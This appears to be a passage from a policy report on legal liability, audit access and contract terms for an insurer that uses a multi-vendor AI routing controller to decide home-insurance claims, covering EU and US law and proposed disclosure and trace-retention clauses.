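If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect, the link or both are likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption. An operator that never kept a trace may have nothing to disclose, and the directive does not specify whether deleting evidence counts as failing to disclose it. But without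 a trace, the operator would also struggle to rebut a presumption.

EU data-protection law may be more useful for the refused claim itself. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of significant decisions that software makes without human involvement. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The policyholder could probably use this right, because models both decide and review the claims, but it might not apply if a member of staff genuinely made the decision.

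### US laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, which the law defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that only coordinates other companies' models does not meet the training condition, however many frontier models it calls.

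Training a controller is unlikely to change that. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter controller, the size of the larger Conductor, on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, or 0.6% of the threshold. A company that built its controller by further training a very large model could reach the threshold, because California counts the original training along with later modifications.

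New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also target large developers of frontier models. They may apply to the vendors of A, B and C, but they mainly address severe harm, so a wrongly refused insurance claim would not normally trigger a report. The independent audits that Illinois requires from 2028 will examine the developers and are not meant to cover the insurer's routing rule or vote. A company that both develops frontier models and operates a controller, as Google does, is subject to these laws because of the models it trains.

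A reasonable argument for this limit is that each vendor's safeguards still apply to every call. But Fugu-Ultra's benchmark results suggest that a company can sell a more capable system than any of its suppliers sells, without training a frontier model itself. And when a task is divided among vendors, no single vendor can check all of it. A law based on training computation therefore misses risks that arise from combining models.

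### What access auditors have today

An auditor hired by the insurer generally has only the rights that the insurer's contracts provide. Microsoft's instructions for Researcher refer customers to terms that make Anthropic a subprocessor. Under EU data-protection law, a subprocessor handles personal data for a company that is itself handling it for the customer. This arrangement gives the customer rights to check how Microsoft and Anthropic protect personal data, but does not by itself give the customer a right to find out why a model reached a conclusion or to rerun an old request. An insurer that used Researcher on claim files could therefore ask who processed them, but would need other contract terms to investigate a bad report.

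Regulators have stronger powers. Under the July amendment, the Commission's AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system and retain data, and appoint independent auditors. It has exclusive responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group. National authorities would supervise the insurer's three-vendor service. Responsibility for Google's gateway is less clear, because the regulation doesn't specify who supervises a system when only some of its models come from the operator.

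The AI Act does not guarantee an outside audit of high-risk insurance systems before they go into use. Among the uses listed in Annex III, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems. VeriRouter relies on an independent auditor, but Yao and colleagues do not specify how that auditor should decide whether a rule is acceptable.

Logging standards are also incomplete. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the supporting technical standards were late. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, has separate fields for the model an application requested and the model that responded. An auditor could compare the two fields to find fallbacks across vendors, but only if each host fills in the second one honestly. Companies may also be unable to find logs they have kept. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes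 that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve its records.

### Whether operators should disclose routing decisions

Without disclosure, a customer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the controller misbehaved or a good model made an ordinary mistake. Yao and colleagues argue that this uncertainty weakens the effect of reputation, since an operator can cut costs or favour affiliated models and leave customers to blame the models for the results. Disclosure would also let the insurer check that its claim files never went to a vendor it had excluded.

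Operators have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including the risks of imitation, manipulation and lost privacy described earlier. Schnurr adds that answering broad or speculative questions from many customers would be expensive, and that suppliers who fear excessive duties might refuse to serve high-risk uses such as medical treatment.

These reasons justify keeping the rule and its training data from the public, but they are much weaker reasons for refusing to tell the insurer which models worked on one disputed claim. The insurer already has the claim file, so the models' names reveal little more about the policyholder, and a competitor could learn almost nothing from a single case. An insurer could try to copy the method by asking about thousands of claims, but the operator could limit disclosure to disputed ones.

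Schnurr distinguishes three levels of disclosure, which the insurer and the operator could adapt. The operator would publish the controller's purpose and general method. Under a confidentiality agreement, the insurer would receive test results, notices of changes and the trace of any disputed claim. Only an auditor would examine the full routing rule, the scores and known security weaknesses. Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for giving information to a third party instead of the provider, but Schnurr thinks contracts could provide for this, since the provider would still receive the auditor's assurance.

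Disclosing information only to an auditor protects the operator's secrets, but the insurer then has to trust the auditor's judgement. An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the insurer should help choose the auditor, decide which questions the audit covers and receive the findings, including any failures. The auditor also needs permission to give the insurer the evidence behind a particular wrong decision, because a general certificate won't help settle a claim.

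### Contract terms to agree before an incident

The insurer has the most bargaining power before it signs. Since its home-insurance service probably falls outside the high-risk rules, the contract with the controller operator may be its only dependable source of evidence. The operator can promise only what its own suppliers allow, so the operator needs matching terms from the vendors and hosts.

1. Notice of model changes. The operator should announce any change of model, version, host, prompt or voting rule early enough for the insurer to repeat its tests, for example 30 days ahead. For emergencies, such as the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the contract can require notice on the same day. The operator should send these notices without waiting for a request, because the insurer can't ask about a change it doesn't know has happened. It should also report serious faults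 that other customers have found in the same models.

2. Retention of traces. The operator should keep the full trace for as long as a policyholder can challenge the decision, and suspend deletion once a dispute begins. For damage under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the liable company, generally within an overall limit of ten years. The contract should also provide for the insurer to receive the traces if the operator closes or the insurer changes supplier.

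3. Replay access. The insurer and its auditor need the right to rerun a disputed claim on the original model versions and settings. The contract should state how many runs they may make and who pays for them. If a vendor plans to retire a model, the operator should give enough warning to replay all open disputes first.

4. A named party for investigation. One company, normally the controller operator, should have to collect evidence from every vendor and host and report by a fixed date. The contract should name a contact at each company and someone with authority to stop the service. If the operator's own routing rule is under suspicion, the independent auditor should lead the investigation instead.

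A large vendor may refuse to change its standard terms for one insurer. The insurer can then leave that vendor's model out of the pool, or send it only claims that staff will decide themselves. Before signing, and once a year afterwards, the insurer can pick an old test claim at random and ask the operator to produce its trace and replay it within the agreed time.
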